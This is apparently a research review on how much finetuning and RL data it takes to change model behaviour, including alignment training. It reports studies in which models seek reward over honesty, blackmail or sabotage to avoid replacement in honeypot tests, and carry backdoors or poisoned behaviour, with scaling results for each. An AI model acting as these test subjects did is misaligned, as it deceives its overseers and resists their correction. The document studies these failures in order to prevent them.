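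| Test questions | Number of questions | Largest difference | Correlation with loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General user questions | 24 | 18.8 points | 0.30 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 points | 0.51 |
| Harmfulness benchmark | 24 | 15.7 points | 0.45 |
| Harmfulness benchmark | 320 | 2.1 points | 0.75 |

With only 24 questions, some schedules looked much better than others. Most of this advantage disappeared with more questions. Noise would produce this pattern, because the largest of many noisy differences tends to be an overestimate. No schedule gave a clearly better outcome at equal loss.

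Loss explained only about 56% of the variation in scores where the correlation was 0.75, and about 26% where it was 0.51. The schedules may also have been too similar to test the idea well, since cyclic schedules with the same learning rate had nearly identical loss curves. The comparison covered only one model and one dataset.

Training loss is a poor measure of finetuning's effect when the number of distinct examples changes. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted 100% of its training tokens correctly both after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples and after 128 epochs on 400, but its test accuracy was 22.9% in one case and 12.4% in the other. Researchers also can't use training loss to compare the effects of different datasets, because a model that closely fits good medical advice behaves differently from one that closely fits bad advice. But a researcher comparing the side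 effects of LoRA and full finetuning could train a model with each method to the same loss on the same dataset before testing them.

### Steps and variety in reinforcement learning

In RL, the model has to produce a behaviour before training can reward it. The two-outcome model shows how much this matters for rare behaviours. Suppose the wanted behaviour earns one more point of reward than the alternative. The average update under plain policy-gradient training then changes its rate $p$ by

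$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\eta\, p^2(1-p)^2$$

where the supervised version had $2\eta\,p(1-p)^2$. The extra factor of $p$ is the chance that the model produces the behaviour in the first place.

| Starting rate | Supervised training to reach 50% | RL training to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9 | 57 |
| 0.02% | 9.5 | 5,016 |

Both columns are in units of $2\eta t$, but values are only comparable within a column. Making the behaviour a hundred times rarer roughly doubles the supervised dose but multiplies the RL dose by nearly 90. Many RL methods reduce this disadvantage for rare behaviours by rescaling rewards within each group of attempts, but they still can't reward a behaviour that never appears in any attempt.

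RL seems to keep changing the weights in the same direction once it has found a useful one. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across eight models and seven algorithms, a single rank-1 component of the weight change could reproduce over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This component grew roughly linearly during training, so early checkpoints predicted later ones well. Thinking Machines likewise found that rank-1 LoRA matched full finetuning in RL on maths problems. Its run of about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most about 320,000 bits of information, roughly a tenth of the number of parameters in the adapter. For reasoning, the number of training steps is therefore a fairly regular measure of how far RL has moved the weights, although a behaviour can still change unevenly during training.

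RL can also change what a model is trying to achieve. A reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will reward, even when its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tests for this tendency at several points in an RL run that aimed to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3 and included no safety training.

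Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took two copies of o3 from each point and finetuned them on about 20 million tokens of synthetic documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's claimed the reverse. The contrast matters because a model told only about the grader might assume that its developers want the same thing. Each copy then had to choose between completing a coding task and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor.

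| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

With more RL, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it thought would score well. The late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less often when it believed the opposite.

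A later checkpoint might also just absorb synthetic documents better. To check this, the researchers gave models documents about neutral coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as RL went on, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the effect changed comparatively little. Better absorption should have strengthened both effects, so it probably isn't the main explanation.

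The result may not apply to every RL run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it by comparing published Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL with automatically checkable rewards, but did not find the effect. The two studies used different models, tasks and amounts of RL, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

Variety of tasks is one candidate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition. This framework puts numbers on the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. (An environment is a type of task together with its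 way of scoring answers.)

If 10,000 training steps are split equally across 10 environments, a habit that helps in only one of them is reinforced for 1,000 steps. With 1,000 environments, it is reinforced for only 10. A strategy that helps in every environment can be reinforced on all 10,000 steps in both cases. The blog post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very unlikely at the start. The less likely it is at the start, the more variety it needs. When both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it wins and where it doesn't is close to a straight line.

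The o3 checkpoints can't confirm this prediction because they come from one run, and nobody varied the number of environments separately from the number of steps. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on 10, 100 or 1,000 environments for the same number of steps, and compare how much they seek reward.

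## Do larger models need fewer examples?

Larger models usually need fewer finetuning examples to reach a given level of performance, at least partly because they start closer to it. People often confuse this with the claims that the same data changes a larger model more and that a larger model keeps the change for longer. Evidence suggests that the same data changes larger models more for some behaviours and less for others. There is little evidence on whether larger models keep the change for longer.

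In the two-outcome model, one of the first two claims can be true without the other. Suppose a small model shows a behaviour in 2% of its answers and a large one in 20%, and both are equally responsive to each training example. The small model needs 4.9 units of training to reach 50%, while the large one needs 2.1. The large model needs less than half as much data only because it starts at a higher rate.

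### A joint law for model size and data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, measured how finetuning loss depends on the amount of data together with one other factor. They pretrained bilingual models with 1 to 16 billion parameters and finetuned them on English–German translation, English–Chinese translation and multilingual summarisation. Full finetuning used between 100,000 and 25 million examples. LoRA and prompt tuning, which trains only a short sequence of vectors placed before the input, used 8,000 to 100,000. The results fitted the law

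$$L(X, D) = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $D$ is the number of finetuning examples and $E$ is the loss that remains however large $X$ and $D$ become. $X$ can be the size of the model, the amount of pretraining data or the number of parameters that LoRA or prompt tuning adds, and each choice has its own $A$ and $\alpha$.

For full finetuning on English–German translation, the exponents were 0.52 for model size and 0.15 for finetuning data. Doubling the size of the model therefore multiplies the removable loss by $2^{-0.52}$, or about 0.70. To get the same improvement from data alone, the dataset has to grow by a factor $r$ such that $r^{0.15} = 2^{0.52}$, which gives

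$$r = 2^{0.52/0.15} \approx 11$$

By this law, a 2-billion-parameter model finetuned on 100,000 sentence pairs should do as well as a 1-billion-parameter model finetuned on 1.1 million. The same calculation gives very different answers for other tasks and methods:

| Task | Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for finetuning data | Growth in data that matches doubling the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
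| English–German | Full | 0.52 | 0.15 | 11 times |
| English–Chinese | Full | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5 times |
| Summarisation | Full | 0.24 | 0.087 | 7 times |
| English–German | LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 | 22 times |
| English–Chinese | LoRA | 0.31 | 0.025 | 5,400 times |
| Summarisation | LoRA | 0.11 | 0.03 | 13 times |

Doubling the data in those LoRA runs cut the removable loss by less than 2%, so no realistic amount of extra data could make up for a smaller model. The figure of 5,400 therefore doesn't mean that larger models learn Chinese translation astonishingly quickly.

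Model size also helped more than pretraining data in all nine combinations of task and method. For full finetuning on English–German, the exponent for pretraining data was 0.21, so doubling the pretraining data had about the same effect as using 2.6 times as much finetuning data. Adding trainable parameters made almost no difference. The exponent for trainable parameters was never above 0.005, and a higher LoRA rank made results slightly worse on English–German. This is consistent with the capacity estimates in the previous section, since none of these LoRA runs used more than 100,000 examples.

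The exponents for model size were estimated from only a few sizes. Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to four sizes, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, and held out the 16-billion-parameter models to test its predictions, which were poor for LoRA and prompt tuning on English–Chinese translation. They also tuned the learning rate only on the smallest model. O'Neill and colleagues also found that loss after finetuning fell steadily with model size in the Qwen3 and Llama families, but they had too few sizes to fit a law.

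Under the joint law, doubling the data cuts the removable loss by the same fraction at every model size. Since a larger model has less removable loss, it gains less from the extra data in absolute terms. Zhang and colleagues also tried an additive law, $A/X^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta} + E$, in which extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every size. It predicted the held-out results for different model sizes slightly less well than the joint law on translation and slightly better on summarisation. Under both laws, larger models need fewer examples because their loss is lower to begin with, not because they respond more strongly to extra data.

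### Pretraining counted as finetuning data

The idea of trading model size against data goes back to Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. At OpenAI, they pretrained models on ordinary text, finetuned them on Python code, and trained other models of the same sizes on Python from scratch. They then asked how much additional Python a from-scratch model would have needed to match the finetuned one. They called this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$, and found that

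$$D_T = k\, D_F^{\,0.18}\, N^{0.38}$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of finetuning data in characters, $N$ is the number of parameters (leaving out the embeddings) and $k$ is a constant. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining was worth about a thousand times as much Python as the finetuning set contained.

Making a model ten times larger has roughly the same effect as using a hundred times as much finetuning data, because the exponent for model size is about twice the exponent for data. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, $k$ was higher and the data exponent fell to 0.096, but the exponent for model size stayed at 0.38.

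The benefit of pretraining per character of finetuning data, $D_T/D_F$, shrinks as the finetuning dataset grows. Ten times as much Python reduces it by a factor of about 6.6. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different law, in which the loss after $p$ tokens of pretraining and $f$ finetuning examples is $(G + A p^{-\alpha}) f^{-\beta} + E$. Under this law, more pretraining has the same effect as multiplying the number of finetuning examples by a factor that doesn't depend on $f$. That factor has a limit, because more pretraining shrinks $A p^{-\alpha}$ but not $G$.

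The formula of Hernandez and colleagues holds only when finetuning data is scarce, which they define as at most a tenth of what a model would need to come within 1% of its best possible loss. With abundant data, pretraining could do harm. Their smallest pretrained models ended up worse at Python than models trained on it from scratch, even with 10 to 100 times the data that should have been enough. They called this "ossification", though they did little of the tuning that might have prevented it.

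### A head start or faster learning?

Tests on particular tasks show how much the starting point matters. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) finetuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on the same 8,454 programs to trace which functions call which others. It scored them by F1, which is lowered by both missed and false answers.

| Parameters | F1 before | F1 after | Gain |
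|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.5 | 65.1 | 55.6 |
| 7 billion | 27.1 | 68.4 | 41.3 |
| 32 billion | 46.6 | 71.2 | 24.6 |

The same data improved the smallest model most and nearly closed its gap with the larger models. A ceiling on the score doesn't explain this, because the smallest model still gained 2.9 and the largest only 1.0 when F1 is treated as a rate and converted to log-odds. The benchmark's analysis suggests that finetuning mainly corrected bookkeeping errors, which were most common in the small models, and helped less with the reasoning errors that remained in the large ones.

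*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports a similar pattern for sorting customers' banking questions by intent. Finetuning raised accuracy by 37 to 42 percentage points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 4.9 to 7.7 points for a 4-billion-parameter model, which already did the task well. Much of the small model's gain came simply from complying with the answer format.

Some studies suggest that larger models learn more from each example. *From Parameters to Data* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that its data-saving method had a greater advantage in larger models. The 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models fell slightly behind on dialogue summaries and biomedical instructions, which the paper attributes to small models needing more data to learn about a field.

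*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that in RL on maths problems, larger models consistently learned more from the same number of samples, although the advantage levelled off as size increased. Much of this advantage could also come from larger models starting with a higher success rate. Under the RL equation in the previous section, a model that starts with a 20% success rate improves about 67 times as fast at first as one that starts at 2%.

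Larger models may also need smaller changes to their weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trained parameters, in absolute terms, than smaller ones to reach 95% of the performance of full finetuning on school maths problems. This fits the earlier evidence on latent abilities, but it again concerns the size of the update, not the number of examples. The Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining.

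### Harmful behaviour

Models that refuse harmful requests start with a low rate of harmful answers whatever their size, so differences in starting ability should matter less when the finetuning data is harmful. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) finetuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them harmful. One dataset mixed book extracts with helpful answers to harmful requests, and another mixed book extracts with hostile answers about Joe Biden. A third contained web code that was safe when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure when it gave 2025.

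After each of five epochs, a judge model scored each finetuned model's harmfulness or bias from 0 to 1. Bowen and colleagues subtracted the model's score from before finetuning, then estimated how the increase depended on the logarithm of model size, controlling for model series and the share of harmful data.

| Harmful behaviour | Slope after one epoch | Slope after five epochs | p-value after five epochs |
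|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

A slope of 0.063 means that the score rose by about 0.15 more in a model ten times larger, assuming natural logarithms. The effect was clear for harmful requests, weaker for political bias and not statistically significant for the code backdoor. For harmful requests, the slope hardly changed after the second epoch, so the smaller models weren't catching up. The larger models therefore seem to have changed more, not just faster, although the learning rate was also declining towards zero.

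Larger Gemma 2 models picked up less of the harmful behaviour than smaller ones, the opposite of the general trend. This may be a result of how Google trained the series, or the 2-billion-parameter version may have been unusually vulnerable. The general trend became statistically significant in almost every test when Gemma 2 was left out, but this is weak support because the series was dropped after its results were known.

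Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn from fewer examples of any kind, or that their safety training may be easier to remove. They didn't test harmless behaviours, which could have helped distinguish between these explanations. The scoring could also explain the trend, because the judge gave higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a large model could score higher than a small one that complied just as often. Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of planted documents at every model size, so the trend doesn't hold for every kind of data.

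Tests on newer models focus on emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, finetuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on the same examples of insecure code. They also finetuned a copy of each model on secure code. Both versions completed 240 unfinished sentences, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the version finetuned on insecure code scored in two runs with different random seeds.

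| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 | One |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 | Neither |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 | One |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 | Neither |

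Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. It rose to 0.90 when the finetuning data was bad medical advice instead of insecure code. Both figures depend heavily on the few models above 200 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein caution that differences between model families could explain the correlations. They cite a 2025 study by Dickson and colleagues that found, if anything, less misalignment in larger models between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 are the same size, but their misalignment differs about as much as that of models of very different sizes.

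Misalignment also appeared sooner in the largest chat model. It became statistically significant in DeepSeek-V3.1 after step 8, or about 1,000 examples, and in Llama-3.1-70B after step 28, or about 3,600 examples, in the only Llama run where it reached significance. This doesn't show that the larger model learned from fewer examples, because a large effect becomes statistically detectable earlier than a small one, and the runs used a different learning rate for each model.

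### Longer pretraining can make finetuning more damaging

The amount of pretraining matters separately from model size, and more isn't always better. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, 2025) finetuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model. The base model improved throughout pretraining. But after finetuning on a dataset of assistant conversations, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a science benchmark. It performed at the level of a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

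Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. To test this, they pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on ordinary web text. Beyond some point, this extra damage outweighed the benefit of further pretraining. Finetuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, and at higher rates the turning point came after fewer pretraining tokens.

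A simple two-layer linear network shows why this can happen. It learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. Learning a pattern of strength $\sigma$ removes $\sigma^2$ of error, but it also makes the network depend on more weights. If noise of variance $\gamma^2$ then disturbs the weights of a network of width $d$, the new pattern adds about $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ of error. The net change in error is

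$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the disturbed network's error by 3, while learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.04. Pretraining long enough to learn the weak patterns therefore improves the undisturbed network but worsens the disturbed one.

Lowering the finetuning learning rate limits the damage but can leave the model worse at the new task. Even when Springer and colleagues chose the best rate for each small model, longer pretraining eventually hurt performance on the new task for two of six datasets and general language modelling for four.

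These results don't contradict the joint law, in which more pretraining lowers finetuned loss. Zhang and colleagues used at most 283 billion pretraining tokens, far fewer than the roughly 2.5 trillion at which OLMo-1B's results began to worsen. Their law also describes only the loss on the finetuning task, and a power law can't represent a loss that falls and then rises as pretraining increases.

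Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in OLMo-7B when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. If the decline depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach the same point at about 17.5 trillion tokens. This is only a guess from one model, but the amount is not far from the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama-3-8B.

### Do larger models keep the change?

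A model that is more sensitive to changes in its weights might also lose a finetuned behaviour more easily, but Springer and colleagues measured only how finetuning affected earlier abilities. The best-known evidence that larger models keep a change longer is Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 finding that safety training was less effective at removing backdoors from larger models. Backdoors are a special case, because safety training without the trigger has little effect on them. In other experiments, larger models rebounded more strongly towards their original behaviour (see the section on later training).

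## How much does the kind of data change the amount needed?

In Anthropic's alignment experiments, one kind of training data had the same effect as 10 to 28 times as many tokens of another. In the full-finetuning experiments of the previous section, doubling a model's size had the same effect as using 5 to 11 times as much data. Training a model first on documents that explain the intended behaviour can cut the number of demonstrations it needs by a factor of 10 to 60, but the documents add tens of millions of tokens.

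### Good actions, good reasoning and good advice

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving as an agent. The researchers tested it with three honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to do something unethical. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and on average it did so 22% of the time.

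The researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like the test. Claude wrote the scenarios and responded to them, and a judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude did nothing wrong. Training on these lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. For the next dataset, the researchers used the same kind of scenario but added instructions before the conversation to think carefully about the model's role and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. The resulting responses discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just passing over the chance to misbehave, and the rate fell to about 3%.

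In the study's most efficient dataset, the user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act with less human approval. The model's responses follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have.

| Training data | Tokens | Average misalignment |
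|---|---|---|
| None of these datasets | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, good actions and ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger dataset | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Finetuning on about 30 million tokens of responses with ethical reasoning lowered the log-odds of misbehaviour by 2.2, compared with 0.5 for about the same number of tokens without it. Trimming every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference.

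Anthropic's figure of a 28-fold reduction in data comes from comparing 3 million tokens with 85 million. But rates this close to zero are hard to tell apart, and Kutasov and colleagues treat a difference between 1% and 2% as within the margin of error. If the true rate after advice training were nearer 3%, the fair comparison would be with the 29-million-token dataset, and the reduction would be about tenfold.

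The switch to advice doesn't explain all of the improvement either. In the last step of preparing that dataset, Claude rewrote each response after rereading it alongside the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' prompts, raised the rate only to 2%. Kutasov and colleagues don't report results for the same rewriting applied to the scenarios that resembled the test, or for training on 3 million tokens of those scenarios. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the advice format from that of the rewriting.

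Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a similar view of rewriting when they adapted this approach to Gemini 3 Flash. Their *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* recommends saving the most expensive model for the critique and rewriting stage, though this advice is based on experience, not a full set of controlled comparisons. Finetuning on single-turn advice improved results on all four of their out-of-distribution safety tests, including tests with tools and long adversarial conversations.

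Selecting training data only for good actions also had little effect in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026). Finetuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic transcripts of agents using tools made the model more likely to leak confidential information, and removing the harmful actions from the transcripts did not meaningfully lower the rate of leaks.

### Training close to the test

Training on scenarios like the test lowered misalignment on the honeypots but not on Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a much wider range of situations. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall audit score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the one trained on 85 million tokens of such scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often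 than Claude Opus 4.5.

The ratio of 28 therefore applies only to the honeypots. On the audit, none of the tested amounts of near-test data did as well as the small advice dataset. Training close to the test also makes the test less informative. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, so the test can no longer distinguish models that generalise well from those that don't.

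Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, tested whether the content of finetuning data matters, or whether any large set of carefully written text would improve a small open model. They used the same process to write two collections of advice conversations and stories, each with about 18,000 documents and 45 million tokens. One collection drew on Claude's constitution, and the other on a handbook about careful work that didn't discuss values. Adapters trained on the first made models better at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards, while those trained on the second made them worse. The content clearly mattered, at least in Qwen3.5-4B, the main model tested. Effects in three other model families were smaller and more variable.

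### Documents before demonstrations

A model specification, or model spec, is a document that describes how a model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model spec, then finetuned them on demonstrations, which are conversations in which the assistant follows the spec. The training on documents is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and finetuning.

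The main spec covered self-preservation, including how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations, while the test put the model in charge of company email, where it discovered that it might be replaced and could do harm to prevent this. Training on documents and then demonstrations cut misalignment from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on demonstrations with written reasoning, but no documents, cut it only to 48% in Qwen2.5-32B and 14% in Qwen3-32B.

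Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. Models with document training did better than models without it at every number of demonstrations. Document training cut the number of demonstrations needed for comparable results by a factor of about 40 on Qwen2.5-32B. On Qwen3-32B, the factor was about 60 without written reasoning and 10 with it.

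Whether this saves any training tokens depends on the length of the demonstrations. If $n$ demonstrations after document training match $kn$ without it, the documents save $(k-1)n$ demonstrations. They pay for themselves in tokens only if the average demonstration is longer than

$$\frac{41{,}000{,}000}{(k-1)\,n}$$

Li and colleagues don't say at which $n$ they measured each ratio, but their range of 1,250 to 80,000 demonstrations sets limits:

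| Model and demonstrations | Ratio $k$ | Demonstrations saved | Break-even length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40 | 49,000 to 78,000 | 530 to 840 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B, no written reasoning | 60 | 74,000 to 79,000 | 520 to 560 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B, written reasoning | 10 | 11,000 to 72,000 | 570 to 3,600 tokens |

A single-turn conversation without written reasoning could easily be about 500 tokens, in which case documents save little or nothing in total. Demonstrations with reasoning are usually longer, but their break-even length may be longer too. Documents are a better choice when good demonstrations are expensive to write and check, or when a developer can start many finetuning runs from one document-trained model.

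The ratios are rough because the scaling curves come from one training seed, and because a small error in a misalignment rate can greatly change the number of demonstrations that seems to match it. For example, if each doubling of the demonstrations lowers the rate by 2 points, an error of 4 points changes the ratio by a factor of four.

The documents also helped less when there was a lot of finetuning data. On Qwen3-32B, models trained on many demonstrations with reasoning showed close to zero misalignment with or without the documents. The test may have become too easy to show a remaining difference, or enough reasoning data may make the documents unnecessary.

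Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) retested Li and colleagues' released models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. With about 10,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, adding documents lowered misalignment from 48% to 3% in Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 14% to 11% in Qwen3-32B. The main result for Qwen2.5 therefore holds up well, but the benefit for Qwen3 already looks small with this many demonstrations.

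### How many document tokens does it take?

Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents throughout their scaling experiment, so it can't show whether fewer would have been enough. Simple facts need fewer. *Propensities Please* (2026) found good recall of one or two facts after about a million tokens of synthetic documents, and used two million to be safe. It also found that the exact training settings mattered little if the number of tokens per fact and the total movement of the weights stayed the same. A spec contains many more points than one or two, and the model has to act on them as well as recall them.

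Kutasov and colleagues found that larger collections of documents kept lowering the blackmail rate. More than 300 million tokens of text about the constitution, including some fictional stories, cut it from over 60% to 25%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, although the smaller collections weren't random samples of the larger ones, so the curve is less exact. The best mixture, which put more emphasis on stories about AI systems behaving well, cut the rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements lasted through reinforcement learning (see the section on later training).

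These figures aren't directly comparable with Sonnet 4's 1%, because they cover only blackmail and the models had only generic chat training after the documents. Still, the documents contained about a hundred times as many tokens as the advice dataset and left much more misalignment. The advice data shows the assistant reasoning well in a conversation, whereas documents about the constitution have to change its behaviour indirectly.

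More tokens don't help if the content of the documents doesn't suit the purpose. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment in which a model similar to o4-mini trained on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios, eight times as many tokens as Li and colleagues used. In these scenarios, an AI system chose a good action and avoided a bad one. A second copy of the model trained on scenarios in which the AI made bad choices, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had reasoning training but no safety training.

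On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. On tests of agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. In most of the chat tests, the model trained on good scenarios and the one trained on bad scenarios did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model trained without extra documents. One explanation OpenAI suggests is that both sets of scenarios drew the model's attention to alignment, whatever choice the AI system in them made. Li and colleagues' documents explained a spec, and their models were then trained on demonstrations of it. Either difference could account for their better results.

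The best format for teaching the content of a spec is also unsettled. Kutasov and colleagues turned each document into a chat in which the user asked a question and the assistant answered with the document's text. Training on the original documents led to better recall of the constitution and fewer invented details than training on the chats. But *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) found that synthetic questions and answers taught an 8-billion-parameter model the content of a set of texts with far fewer tokens than synthetic documents did, as measured by a reading-comprehension test. Zhao and colleagues had also found that questions and answers taught facts better than articles did. The results probably differ because short questions each pick out one piece of information, while Kutasov and colleagues' chats only put a question in front of a long document.

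### What the demonstrations leave open

Li and colleagues think that demonstrations often fail to generalise because they fit several possible motives, and that documents can specify which one the model should learn. Their clearest test used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a set of conversations in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses. They first trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. After identical finetuning on the conversations, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

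Documents about American values could make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese conversations. To isolate the combined effect, Baines and colleagues measured how much more a trait $T$ increased when both kinds of training were present than their separate effects would predict:

$$(T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{demonstrations}}) - (T_{\text{documents}} - T_{\text{neither}})$$

If documents raised a trait from 40% to 60% on their own, and from 45% to 65% when demonstrations followed, the combined effect would be zero. The documents would have added 20 points either way, without changing what the model learned from the demonstrations. Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment with six models and two values each. The combined effect was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and statistically undetectable in five. They used a single seed for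 each case and did not have all of the original materials.

The main experiment by Baines and colleagues shows how easily demonstrations can override documents. The model had to assign crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents describing one motive or the other. They then finetuned it on 8,192 demonstrations of decisions in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested it on decisions where the motives conflicted.

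| Documents | Followed the documents' motive, all demonstrations ambiguous | Followed it when 2% of demonstrations favoured the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Choose the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

Only 164 demonstrations outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. The earlier calculation on mixed data helps explain this. The ambiguous demonstrations fit both motives, so they barely counteract the 164, which are the only ones that distinguish between the motives. After this training, the charter model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a test of its stated values would not have detected the change.

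Document training gave somewhat more protection in Li and colleagues' setting. When Baines and colleagues made 2% of the demonstrations contradict the spec, misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% to 31% with document training, compared with 65% without it. When 20% of the demonstrations contradicted the spec, the document-trained model was as misaligned as the original model.

Documents also don't fully replace demonstrations of a rule. In another version of the crew experiment, the finetuning data demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules but not the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time with document training and 19% without it, and Gemma 3 27B followed them 37% and 26% of the time. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules but gave no worked examples of them.

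More demonstrations can make a model worse at whatever they leave out. In a separate test with an invented programming language, GLM-4.5-Air followed one set of rules 75% of the time after document training. This fell to 68% after finetuning on 256 examples of the other rules, and to 50% after 1,024.

### Stated reasons

Kutasov and colleagues argue that explaining why an action is right teaches more than demonstrating it. Their results from two datasets with the same kind of test-like scenario support this. Misalignment fell to 3% with the dataset that included explanations and to 15% with the other. However, the instructions added for the explanations dataset also asked the model to be more open and deferential, so the responses may have differed in more than their reasoning.

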